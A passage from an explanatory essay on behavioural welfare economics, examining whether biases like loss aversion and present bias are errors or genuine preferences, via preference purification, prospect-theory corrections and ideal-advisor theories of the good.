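| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
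| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first offers a 62 percent chance of at least €9 and the second only 58 percent. By the last of the six rules, everyone should choose the first. But someone who chooses it has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and learning that she could have had €30. If she wants to avoid regretting her choice, she may prefer the second.

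Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the rule and endorsed it at the end. They counted it as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. Of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions, about 70 percent were intentional. The exception was the rule that the pair above tests, for which intentional violations were not significantly more common than mistakes. The researchers could clearly classify about half of the participants, and 52 percent of those intentionally broke at least one rule.

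### Irrational for one person and not for another

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has turned this kind of test into a definition. In 2010 he proposed that behaviour is rational for a person if she does not want to change it after someone shows her an analysis of it. An earlier version he wrote with David Schmeidler, quoted by Ferreira, asks whether she regrets her choices after seeing the analysis "but with no additional information". The last condition matters because a person who regrets a bet after seeing it lose has learned only that she was unlucky.

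So the same choice can be irrational for one person and rational for another. Preferring Gamble 4 was irrational for Savage because he took it back, but it would be rational for someone who heard his argument and kept her answer. But Savage himself believed that the sure-thing principle had a claim to "universality, or objectivity", much like a rule of logic, and Dietrich and colleagues argue that he would not have given it up just because most people rejected it.

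Gilboa's definition also has less comfortable results. Someone who doesn't understand the analysis, and so sees no reason to change, counts as rational. This may describe some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. Ninety percent of them selected the rule that a gamble with better chances should be chosen, the most popular of the six, yet people left about half of their violations of it unchanged. Some may have been tired, since conflicts that came up late in the session were somewhat more likely to go unresolved. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would also count as rational if he was happy with his attitude after hearing what philosophers think of it.

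### Paying to restrict one's own choices

Paying to prevent a choice is more convincing than telling a researcher that one regrets it, because saying so is easy. A person might put her savings in an account that charges for early withdrawals, or give a friend money to keep if she smokes. Economists call this commitment, and they often treat a willingness to pay for it as a sign that people recognise their own present bias.

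Under the usual formula with β at 0.7, a person today values 120 units of enjoyment in 53 weeks at 14 units more than 100 in 52 weeks. If she knows she will take the 100 when the time comes, she should be willing to give up as much as 14 units of enjoyment today to remove that option. A person with β equal to 1 would carry out her plan anyway, so she would have no reason to give up anything.

This evidence has several limits. A person who wrongly expects to stick to her plan will pay nothing for a commitment, though she may regret the result more than anyone. Paying also doesn't always mean admitting an error. On the temptation theory that Ericson and Laibson describe, someone may pay to have the ice cream removed because refusing it is unpleasant, even if she would have refused it. Someone else may lock up her savings to have an excuse when relatives ask for a loan. Finally, a commitment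 is evidence of what the person thought when she bought it, but the question may be whether her earlier self should overrule her later one.

We also can't use commitment to judge a pattern that never varies. Someone who dislikes losses as much in advance as on the day would never want to stop herself from refusing a bet, so her failure to pay for commitment doesn't show that her loss aversion is a preference.

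### Preferences based on values

Another approach is to look for a standard that the person holds all the time. DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* describes Joe, who must choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Joe is committed to his health, meaning that he consistently cares about it across situations and thinks he has good reasons to. Choices that fit a plan based on this commitment express what DesRoches calls "values-based preferences". Other things being equal, satisfying them is evidence that Joe is better off.

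Joe could make sure he chooses fruit by drinking a litre of water before he goes in, which would be uncomfortable but would reduce his craving for cake. DesRoches thinks Joe would do better to be "resolute" and carry out his plan, because he would get the fruit without the discomfort.

Suppose Joe will face the same choice between cake and fruit 100 times. Whenever the cake is in front of him, he wants cake this time and fruit every other time. If he acts on that wish each time, he will eat 100 slices of cake. But at every moment, even when he is looking at the cake, he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake. The earlier Joe and the later Joe therefore both reject the policy of always giving in, so the argument for resoluteness doesn't depend on trusting the earlier one more.

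This improves on comparing a single plan with a single lapse, but Joe has options besides all cake or all fruit. With the cake in front of him, he would most like one slice now and 99 pieces of fruit later, and a healthy diet has room for that. DesRoches accepts this and lets Joe eat cake when his plan allows it, when he has reconsidered and given up the commitment, or when a strong wish temporarily outweighs it. To judge whether a wish is strong enough, Joe should ask whether he would be willing to act on every wish of the same strength. Cake at a best friend's wedding might pass this test, provided, DesRoches adds in *Which Option is Best for Me?*, that such occasions don't come up too often.

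An outsider who sees Joe eating cake can't tell whether he has made an error or an exception. Joe may not know either. He could truthfully say that he values both his health and being spontaneous, and valuing his health doesn't determine how spontaneous he should be. DesRoches limits the proposal to "self-acknowledged self-control problems", in which the person already agrees that something is going wrong. That makes it useful for a smoker who wants to quit, but not for someone who sees nothing wrong with how she chooses.

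### Which moment, which explanation and how much pressure

DesRoches discusses a version of Joe's story by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden in which Joe takes the cake in the cafeteria and later regrets it in front of a mirror. The mirror makes him think about his waistline, just as the display made him think about cake. Anyone who says his regret shows that the cake was an error has to explain why he reasons better at the mirror than in the cafeteria.

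Ferreira answers the question of timing by counting only "confirmed choices", those the person would want herself to repeat when someone assesses her welfare. Suppose a woman asks for an apple a week ahead but chooses a Snickers bar on the day. If she later says she would want herself to choose the Snickers, then the Snickers is better for her, as she sees it at that later time. Asking people what they would want themselves to choose adds information that observing their choices doesn't provide. Ferreira cites a study in which 929 people considered hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to take a job that pays more but leaves less time for sleep. In 28 percent of cases, what they thought they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose.

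But if the woman gives a different answer a month later, the Snickers will no longer be better for her. Ferreira accepts that people's answers can change and presents confirmed choices as a fallible guide to welfare. With this rule, an economist knows which answer to use on the day of the assessment, but the rule gives no reason to trust that answer more than the next one.

The way gambles are explained can also affect what people choose, even when the explanation is accurate, as Dr A's and Dr S's both were. Herweg and colleagues note that earlier experimenters found much less sign of regret when they described gambles in words than when they lined up the outcomes in a table. A table makes it easy for people to see the winnings they could miss out on. Whether this informs or distracts them depends on whether they ought to care about what they might have won.

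An economist who says nothing may leave a real mistake uncorrected, but one who keeps explaining will eventually pressure people into agreeing just so they can leave. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants only that their choices differed from what the rule prescribed, and some still changed their choices to fit absurd rules.

A defender of the test can reply that these are all questions of fact about the person's own standards, so nobody else has to decide how that person ought to reflect. Savage approved of the table of tickets, and an economist could have found that out by asking him. One could also ask Joe whether he trusts his judgment more at the mirror, or ask a participant whether she felt pushed.

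This reply works when people have settled standards. The people who gave up a sure $10 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would presumably reject their choice whenever they were asked and whoever explained it. But Joe may trust the mirror while he is standing at it, then decide over lunch that it makes him vain. If we ask him which opinion he trusts, his answer may depend on when we ask and how we word the question. If his answer keeps changing, he has no standard for the economist to report, and an economist who picks one of his answers is using her own standard.

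### Someone who keeps her loss aversion

Suppose Clara turns down an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. An economist tries the kind of argument that worked on Savage. He takes 100 from Clara's purse, puts it on the table, and lets her either take it back or toss a coin for 250 or nothing. This is the same choice as the original offer, since she ends up where she started if she takes the money back, and 150 ahead or 100 behind if she tosses. But if she thinks of the money on the table as no longer hers, neither option involves a loss. The toss is worth 125 on average and taking the money is worth 100, so she feels inclined to toss.

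Clara now has two conflicting preferences. She may decide that moving the money made things clearer, and that she was silly to refuse the first offer. If so, her refusal was a bias by her own standard.

Or she may say that the 100 was still hers when it was on the table, and that losing it would matter more to her than winning 150. She follows the arithmetic, has a fair idea of how a loss would feel, and gives the same answer next week. Her refusal is rational under Gilboa's definition. Herweg and colleagues did not test loss aversion, but the people who knowingly broke their rules suggest that someone like Clara isn't far-fetched.

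Clara's case raises no doubts about timing, explanation or pressure, so the economist can report her standard as a fact. Someone who thinks only the final sums matter can accept this fact and still say Clara is wrong, as most people would say about the man who ignores future Tuesdays. To answer that critic, the economist has to claim that Clara's considered opinion decides what is good for her. That claim is a value judgment, and Clara can't make it true by repeating that she prefers to refuse.

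The claim is attractive because it leaves Clara in charge of her own life. It also means that whether loss aversion is a bias depends on the person. In Reck and Seibold's model, π would be 1 for Clara and 0 for someone who takes back her refusal, although both made the same choice. Ferreira suggests aiming nudges only at people who don't confirm their own behaviour, such as smokers who would like to quit. A government can do this when it can ask people individually. If it has to set one retirement age or one tax for everybody, it must also decide how to weigh those who want its help against those who don't.

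## The preferences left when errors are removed

A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient to reflect on her choices, and a government can't ask every taxpayer to. Economists have therefore tried to infer what people would choose without errors, using only the choices and statements they have already made. The analyst starts from someone's actual preferences, subtracts the effects of faulty reasoning, and treats what is left as what the person really wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification, and its results are purified preferences. If economists could do it without drawing on their own views about what is good for people or how people ought to reason, P3 would be false.

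### From missing facts to missing willpower

The economist John Harsanyi proposed something similar as early as 1958. He later illustrated the idea in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* with the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for B because he wrongly believes it is the best. Harsanyi says that Ron's actual preference is for B but his informed preference is for A, because he would want A if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. This is close to Bernheim's account of Norma and the boxes of fruit. Anyone who knows about medicine and knows that Ron wants to recover can find the error.

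Harsanyi also set aside some preferences as "spurious". A man who washes his hands dozens of times a day may have no false beliefs about germs, but Harsanyi thought that such a compulsion goes against the man's true preferences "at a deeper level". More information about germs would not show which level is deeper. Harsanyi relied on drug addicts' own careful judgment. An addict who thinks it over, decides to quit and seeks medical help has an informed preference for quitting, even if he seldom resists the urge. Someone who carefully decides to keep taking the drug has an informed preference for taking it.

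In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein extended the list of errors. They want to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, and what customers choose depends on where she puts it, so she can't simply give them what they would have chosen anyway. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should pick the arrangement that makes customers best off.

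To do this by the customers' own judgment, she has to know what they would choose without errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that this helps her only if their error-free choices would be the same whatever was at the front. If those choices also depended on the display, she could not use them to decide what to put there. Thaler and Sunstein never argue that error-free choices would be independent of the display.

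### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify people's preferences treat a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences but depends on the shell for information, complicated calculations and carrying out its decisions. Poor attention, limited intelligence and weak self-control count as faults in the shell. The economists try to work out what the agent would do if the shell worked properly.

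They accept that some errors are easy to identify. Several companies may sell a household the same energy under different tariffs, and people often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, and anyone can rank the tariffs by price.

The error is harder to identify when people value a coffee mug. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. The median value was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. Being handed the mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. There is no equivalent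 of a list of tariffs for checking what the mug is worth to a particular student.

A defender of purification might identify the rational agent with the slow, reflective thinking that many psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. But Infante and colleagues note that slow thinking evolved later, on top of the automatic kind, and that Kahneman describes it as support that people draw on when fast thinking runs into difficulty. Slow thinking may help someone compare the ingredients of two cakes without being able, by itself, to rank cake against fruit. Kahneman also warned that coherent choices need a psychological explanation as much as incoherent ones do. Economists who explain only departures from rationality have not shown that people have a rational chooser inside them.

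### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues test the idea by imagining SuperReasoner, who has none of the faults on Thaler and Sunstein's list. He has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a giant computer and the self-control of Gandhi, and he knows everything in every publication and database. He is otherwise just like Joe, who in this version of the story takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, SuperReasoner's choice shows what Joe really wants. Infante and colleagues ask whether that choice would depend on the position of the cake.

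It might if he regards "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options, much as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. His preferences would then be consistent. Suppose instead that he agrees that the position of the cake is no reason to choose it. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula turned these facts into a single ranking, he could apply it instantly, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula must exist. His values may therefore leave the choice open. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he has to eat something. They argue that he would break no principle of sound reasoning by following his inclination.

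If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, arbitrarily if necessary, nobody could know which ranking Joe's fully rational counterpart would have picked, as with the snacks and kinds of milk. Even if the director could find out, it would be odd to say that Joe had preferred fruit all along because this imaginary counterpart picked it.

The argument shows that the display can influence someone who makes no error, but not that the display never causes errors. If Joe had a dangerous allergy to cream and wanted to live, SuperReasoner would choose the fruit wherever it was. Purification can therefore work when a person's aims determine which option to choose. But economists usually treat the display's effect as evidence of error, and the display could affect SuperReasoner in the same way.

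### Hausman's reply

Hausman had recommended purifying preferences before using them in cost–benefit analysis, though he thinks that preferences are only evidence of welfare and that welfare does not consist in satisfying them. He agrees that there is no inner rational agent, but denies that purification needs one. Suppose that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude from these facts about the real Joe that health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets, and that he would prefer fruit if his reasoning were free of flaws.

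Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that by the inner agent they mean only a capacity to reach the same judgment in every context by reasoning correctly, and that they never supposed economists believed in a literal person inside the person. They argue that Hausman still assumes Joe has this capacity. Joe may care about small pleasures and spontaneity as well as his health. At the counter he has to decide whether to have this cake today, not whether health matters more than pleasure in general, and his answer may depend on what he is paying attention to.

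Joe's regret in front of the mirror doesn't settle this either. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have stood at the counter regretting that he had to eat the cheaper fruit.

Hausman also suggests finding out what people prefer in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that decades of research have made it hard to say what such a presentation would be. As we saw, people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and both ways of asking seem unbiased.

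Hausman seems right if Joe would admit, even with the cake in front of him, that he was about to make a mistake. But if Joe has one opinion at the counter and another in front of the mirror, psychologists can explain both by what he is paying attention to, without calling either pattern of attention correct.

### Removing conflict instead of error

The philosopher Lukas Beck has tried to define purified preferences without relying on any process of correct reasoning. On Beck's account, they are the preferences a person would have if her attitudes fitted together and otherwise differed as little as possible from the ones she has now. It doesn't matter whether she would arrive at them by thinking hard, by having a friend point out the conflicts, or in some other way.

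Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that he has to choose fruit to do so and that the choice is up to him, but he intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict. The conflict disappears if we replace his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit, but it also disappears if he gives up his intention to stay healthy. Each solution takes one change, so we have two coherent versions of Joe who want different things.

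Beck recognises the problem. Giving up on health might conflict with many of Joe's other attitudes, which would favour the fruit. If there is still a tie, Beck would break it with widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. But if someone's attitudes already fitted together and she preferred a diet with plenty of cake, Beck would take her preference as better evidence of her welfare than the general belief about health.

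This is a reasonable way to use evidence, but "health is usually good for people" is a value judgment, though hardly a controversial one. Beck accepts that defenders of purification may have to make some claims of this kind. The definition also requires a way to measure how much a person's attitudes have changed. If someone could resolve a conflict by giving up either one deep value or two passing wishes, counting attitudes would favour giving up the value. Beck replies that the rules of coherence usually leave a choice only between attitudes of the same type, such as two intentions, so differences in importance should rarely matter. But two intentions can differ greatly in importance, as Joe's intentions about his health and his lunch do.

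Beck's definition leaves many preferences that fit the three patterns unchanged. Clara, who refuses an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, understands the bet and stands by her refusal after hearing the argument against it. If none of her other attitudes conflicts with her refusal, there is no error to remove, and her purified preference is still to refuse.

### Correcting Clara's refusal

A procedure from health economics gives the opposite answer. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) consider cases such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They take expected utility theory as the right standard for decisions under risk and prospect theory as the better description of how people decide. They propose fitting prospect theory to the patient's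 answers, then removing the parts that don't belong in expected utility theory.

For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, their version of prospect theory is

value = w⁺(p) · G − λ · w⁻(q) · L

G is the utility a person would gain by winning, compared with where she starts, and L is the utility she would lose by losing. The chances of winning and losing are p and q. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ turn these chances into the weights she acts on. For example, she might treat a 1 percent chance as if it were 5 percent. λ is the extra weight she gives to losses.

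The procedure works like this for Clara:

1. **Estimate her utilities and weights.** To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose her choices show that each unit of money adds the same utility and that she gives an even chance its true weight of ½. She is also indifferent to an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. This means that ½ × 200 = λ × ½ × 100, so λ is 2.
2. **Check that the formula predicts her choice.** The original bet has a value of ½ × 150 − 2 × ½ × 100 = −25, so she refuses it.
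3. **Remove the supposed biases.** Keep her utilities, but set λ to 1 and replace w⁺(p) and w⁻(q) with the actual probabilities.
4. **Recompute.** The value is now ½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = +25, so the analyst recommends the bet.

The change from −25 to +25 comes entirely from the third step. The analyst inferred from Clara's choices that λ was 2, then replaced it with 1 because he had already decided that her extra concern about losses should not count. This is the same decision as setting Reck and Seibold's π to 0.

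Bleichrodt and colleagues have some evidence that the correction improves measurement. Researchers can measure the utility of a health state by asking people what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be just as good as living in that state. They can also set the chance and ask which health state would be just as good as that gamble. Expected utility theory implies the two methods should give the same result, but they usually don't.

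Loss aversion could explain why. Suppose full health is worth 1, death is worth 0, and a certain illness is worth 0.6 to a patient who counts losses double. When asked what gamble between full health and death would be as good as living with the illness, she thinks of the 0.6 as something she could lose. She needs a 75 percent chance of full health, because the possible gain, 0.75 × 0.4, then equals the possible loss, 2 × 0.25 × 0.6. An analyst who ignored loss aversion would conclude that the illness was worth 0.75 to her. But if he asked her which health state was as good as a 75 percent chance of full health, she might think only of what she could gain, and name a milder illness that really is worth 0.75. If he corrects for the double weight, he gets 0.6 for the first illness and 0.75 for the second, so her answers agree. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, similar corrections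 removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, accepts this as evidence that loss aversion causes the discrepancy, but not that the corrected numbers are the patient's true utilities. As with Clara's 100 on the table, the same choice can be seen as involving a possible loss or as a choice between two gains. Sugden compares such pairs of views to the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces, where neither way of seeing it is the correct one.

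Correcting the probability weights raises a similar problem. A person may act as though a 1 percent chance were 5 percent without having a false belief. The experimenter has just told her that the chance is 1 percent, and Infante and colleagues observe that she would say so if asked. She would be making an error if she had tried to calculate expected utility and put in the wrong number, but hardly anyone makes such choices that way.

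### What Clara values and how she pursues it

Thoma argues in *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023) that the correction fails even if prospect theory describes people accurately and they ought to obey expected utility theory. The correction is appealing because it seems to respect people's ends and correct only their choice of means. The utilities are supposed to show how much a person values each outcome, and the analyst then works out how she can best pursue what she values.

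Thoma doubts that the measured utilities show this. People may care about a gamble itself as well as its outcomes, because they enjoy the thrill or dread the uncertainty. Two people could make exactly the same choices, so that the same formula fits both, even though one cares only about money and the other also wants a good chance of not losing anything. The correction might help the first person, but it would remove something the second wants. The analyst can't tell from their choices alone which person he is dealing with.

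The same is true of λ, which may reflect an overreaction to the word "loss" or a real belief that losses are worse. Bleichrodt and colleagues say they want to correct only loss aversion that depends on irrelevant wording, and that any intrinsic reasons for minding losses belong in the person's utility. Thoma replies that the two are hard to separate in practice. She also thinks it goes against the aim of respecting people's ends to assume that nothing they value for its own sake can depend on the frame.

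Some experiments suggest that utilities measured with prospect theory match people's direct judgments of how much they value outcomes when there is no risk. Thoma finds this evidence encouraging but limited. One of the studies used only gambles with two possible gains, so it could not show whether the method handles losses correctly.

Thoma's other objection applies even if the utilities measure exactly how much a person values each outcome. The Cookie Monster values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. He can have 47 cookies for certain or toss a coin for 100 cookies or none. The toss yields 50 cookies on average, but he takes the 47 because he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. He would switch to the toss only if the certain number fell below 45. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, also values every cookie equally, but she chooses the toss over any certain number below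 50.

Neither Cookie Monster nor Cookie Aficionado seems irrational, and both can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory. Cookie Monster's utility function would give 45 cookies half the utility of 100, whereas Cookie Aficionado's would give 50 cookies half the utility of 100. Cookie Monster's function is curved because he is cautious, not because he values the later cookies less. Making him take the toss would respect what he values but force him to pursue it the way his cousin does.

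Thoma argues that the prospect-theory correction does the same to everyone. It takes utilities meant to measure how much a person values each outcome and requires her to maximise their average. This makes her risk-neutral about what she values, which expected utility theory does not require. Clara could value every unit of money equally, dislike taking chances and still satisfy the theory's axioms. Suppose a curved utility function assigns 90 to winning 150 and −110 to losing 100. The bet's expected utility is then ½ × 90 − ½ × 110 = −10, so she refuses it.

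A defender could reply that people who need the correction have already violated expected utility theory, so they must be making some mistake. Thoma grants this, but it doesn't follow that all their caution is a mistake. If they fixed the inconsistency themselves, many would probably remain cautious. She would therefore look for the expected utility model that fits a person's actual choices most closely, and so change those choices as little as possible. Under that model, Clara might well still refuse.

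This alternative also has a drawback. Sugden cites the economist Matthew Rabin, who showed that an expected utility model that fits people's caution about small and medium bets implies implausibly strong caution about large ones. An analyst who wants to respect Clara's refusal might therefore end up with a model that misrepresents her attitude to a mortgage. Thoma prefers the closest fit because she values respecting people's own judgment. Expected utility theory itself gives no reason to prefer a small correction to a large one.

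### The same correction without true preferences

Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could keep such corrections without claiming to have found what people really want. They call this regularisation, and compare it to fitting untidy data into a model. A model of unemployment might assume that every job seeker has one home. Some have two and others have none, so a researcher has to adopt a rule for assigning each of them a location, but she doesn't claim to have discovered where they truly live.

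Sugden argues that this is the most consistent way to read Bleichrodt and colleagues. They write about biases and true preferences, but they blame inconsistent answers on their measuring instruments rather than on irrational patients. They would rather interview people and ask them to reconsider, and they offer the correction for when someone has to decide using "quick and dirty data".

A health service can't avoid such decisions, because it has to divide a limited budget between treatments. Sugden thinks consistency matters more for the official who does this than for the patients. Private citizens may take one choice at a time and not care whether their choices fit together. An official acts on behalf of other people and owes them a consistent justification. The official therefore chooses a theory to describe how people decide, a standard of consistency for his own judgments, and a rule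 for getting from one to the other. Here these are prospect theory, expected utility theory, and the rule that sets λ to 1 and replaces the weights with the actual probabilities. The rule doesn't change preferences that already satisfy the standard.

Beck objects that preferences adjusted to suit an official are poor evidence of what is good for the people who hold them. This is a real limitation, but Sugden's official claims only that the adjusted preferences reasonably approximate what people chose, given his own idea of consistency. Someone with a different idea of consistency could use another rule, such as Thoma's closest fit, and get a different result from the same survey.

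Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by people's welfare, but he thinks regularisation is defensible if officials are open about it. Officials could even use the corrected numbers to steer private choices. An official who did this to Clara could tell her that the bet is worth +25 by the rule he applies to everyone, but not that it is really worth +25 to her or that she made a mistake by refusing it.

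## What a fully informed version of you would want

An official who applies a fixed rule to Clara's bet gives up any claim to know what is really good for her. Several philosophers have tried to work out what is good for a person from facts alone. They hold that it depends on what she would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Many of them call this improved version of her an "ideal advisor".

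The idea starts from ordinary changes of mind. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink what is in a glass after learning that it is poison. If we can describe the advisor's situation without using words such as "good" or "reasonable", then what she would want is a psychological fact. A bias would be an influence on choice that disappears in that situation, and a genuine preference would be one that remains, so P3 would be false.

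### Desires that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed one version in 1979. He called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", although it doesn't require a therapist. A person takes one of her desires and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that these facts consist of the accepted science of her day, anything that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect her desires in a specific way.

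According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt also ruled out swaying the person through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. He worried that any of these could bring in someone's values. He called a desire rational if it would survive the procedure or if the procedure would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. He wanted to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired".

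*Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a 20-year-old who knows that smoking will leave her terrified of dying from lung cancer at 60, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. She already has the information, so Brandt's test is whether her desire to smoke fades when she pictures the illness over and over. If it does, the desire was irrational. If it doesn't, the desire was rational, and her lack of concern for her distant future was not a bias.

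Brandt accepted that some desires might count as rational only because people learned them so firmly in childhood that nothing can remove them. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers would pass Brandt's test, as would those of an alcoholic who has lost his family and job and still can't stop. Harsanyi could set such desires aside because he thought they went against deeper preferences, but under Brandt's test a desire is rational if it survives full information.

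Sennett suggests a third category. A desire would be rational if learning the facts strengthens it, irrational if learning them weakens it, and neither if it stays the same. This describes the alcoholic more naturally. But if Clara already understands her bet and no fact alters her dislike of losing, her loss aversion would fall into the third category, and we still wouldn't know whether to count it in her welfare.

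Repeatedly picturing the facts might also remove desires that seem healthy. Someone who spent every meal picturing her digestion in detail might lose her appetite. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* quotes Brandt's reply to this worry, that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition "would actually diminish it". The book objects that what would happen is no more real here than what could conceivably happen, because nobody has gone through the procedure. That seems too harsh, since there can be a fact about what would happen if someone dropped a glass, even if nobody ever drops it. The more serious difficulty is that even if her appetite would fade, that wouldn't show anything was wrong with it.

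### Many ways to present the same facts

Velleman objected that there are many vivid ways to present the same facts, and they can affect desire differently. The young smoker could study a table of death rates, look at photographs of diseased lungs or listen to a patient struggling to breathe. She could also imagine forty years of cigarettes with her morning coffee. Each could be accurate, but the photographs might put her off smoking, while the table might leave her unmoved and imagining the cigarettes with coffee might make her want to start.

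Brandt asks for an "ideally vivid" presentation. This could mean the one with the strongest effect, but the photographs and the coffee may both have strong effects, in opposite directions. It could also mean the one that gives every fact the weight it deserves, but choosing that presentation requires a value judgment.

A defender of Brandt might have her go through all the accurate presentations. But their effect could depend on their order and on how long she spends on each, so someone would still have to decide, for example, how much time to give the photographs of lungs and how much to give the cup of coffee.

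### An advisor for the person you are

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks for advice instead of waiting to see which desires survive. His definition has three steps:

1. Take an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Add full and vivid knowledge of his body, mind, abilities, history and circumstances, and of the laws that govern them. Make him perfectly good at finding means to his ends. He is now A+.
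2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
3. Whatever satisfies an interest identified in this way is good for A.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, but would still want him to drink them.

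Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because becoming fully informed changes a person's interests. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but Lonnie could still benefit from learning something. Similarly, someone who knew every piece of music might be bored by the songs his actual self loves.

Fanciullo warns in *On Sense and Preference* that satisfying the preferences of your perfectly rational self might leave you indifferent or even upset. This is a good objection to giving people whatever their improved selves would want for themselves. It has less force against Railton, whose fully informed advisor knows what would leave you indifferent. Railton admits, though, that the advisor may find it psychologically impossible to set his own desires aside completely when advising you.

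On Railton's account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his dehydration, his digestion and his tastes. His advisor, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to drink them because of those same facts, but the advisor's wishes don't make anything good for Lonnie. Railton compares this to a fully informed physicist predicting radioactive decay. She may give an event a probability of one fifth because the physical facts make that its probability, but her opinion doesn't affect the atoms.

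Such facts can also help explain what happens to people. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and soon recovers. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then buys 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. After several such trips he starts to want clear drinks whenever he feels this way, perhaps without knowing why. Railton predicts that experience will often bring people's wants closer to their interests, and that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do.

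But Lonnie is an easy case because he lacks a fact and wants to feel better. Bernheim's test for mistakes would probably give the same answer. The advisor would be more useful if she could judge someone who already knows the relevant facts.

### What the advisor says about impatience

Suppose Ada has a β of 0.7 and takes 100 units of enjoyment now over 120 next week, knowing what both options involve. Ada-Plus knows exactly how each option would feel, but she can't work out from this how much next week should count. Being good at finding means to her ends doesn't help either, because Ada's extra concern for the present is part of what Ada wants.

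The advice therefore depends on whether Ada-Plus shares Ada's weighting of time, and on when she gives it:

| | Speaks well in advance | Speaks when Ada chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Ada's weighting (β = 0.7) | Wait, because 84 beats 70 | Take the 100, because 100 beats 84 |
| Gives all times equal weight (β = 1) | Wait, because 120 beats 100 | Wait, because 120 beats 100 |

It isn't clear which of these answers follows from Railton's definition. Ada-Plus has to imagine being in Ada's actual condition and circumstances. If these include Ada's attitude to time and the fact that the 100 is available now, Ada-Plus may want Ada to take it. But if Ada-Plus thinks of the choice as happening on some future date, neither reward is immediate for her, and she will want Ada to wait.

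In a footnote, Railton says that something is good for a person at a given time only if the facts behind the relevant interest exist at that time. So it might have been good for Ada last week that she wait, and good for her today that she take the 100. This position is coherent, but it doesn't tell us whether her earlier plan or her later choice was the mistake. Railton notes that changes in interests over time raise further issues, which he leaves aside.

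If Ada is impatient only because she pictures next week's enjoyment less clearly than today's, vivid knowledge of it might stop her from discounting it. But like Parfit's Proximus, a person can know exactly what a later experience will be like and still care less about it because it is later.

To guarantee that Ada-Plus recommends waiting, we would have to require her to care equally about all times. There are serious arguments for that requirement, but it is a claim about how people ought to care about their future rather than another fact she could learn.

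The test has similar limits for loss aversion. Clara-Plus will correct any wrong forecast of how losing 100 would feel, but if Clara cares about the loss for its own sake, Clara-Plus may care about it too.

### Knowing every life from the inside

For some decisions, the advisor has to compare whole lives. Someone choosing a career may want to know what life would be like after twenty years as a farmer or a journalist. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view", which would include the points of view a person would have in each of her possible lives.

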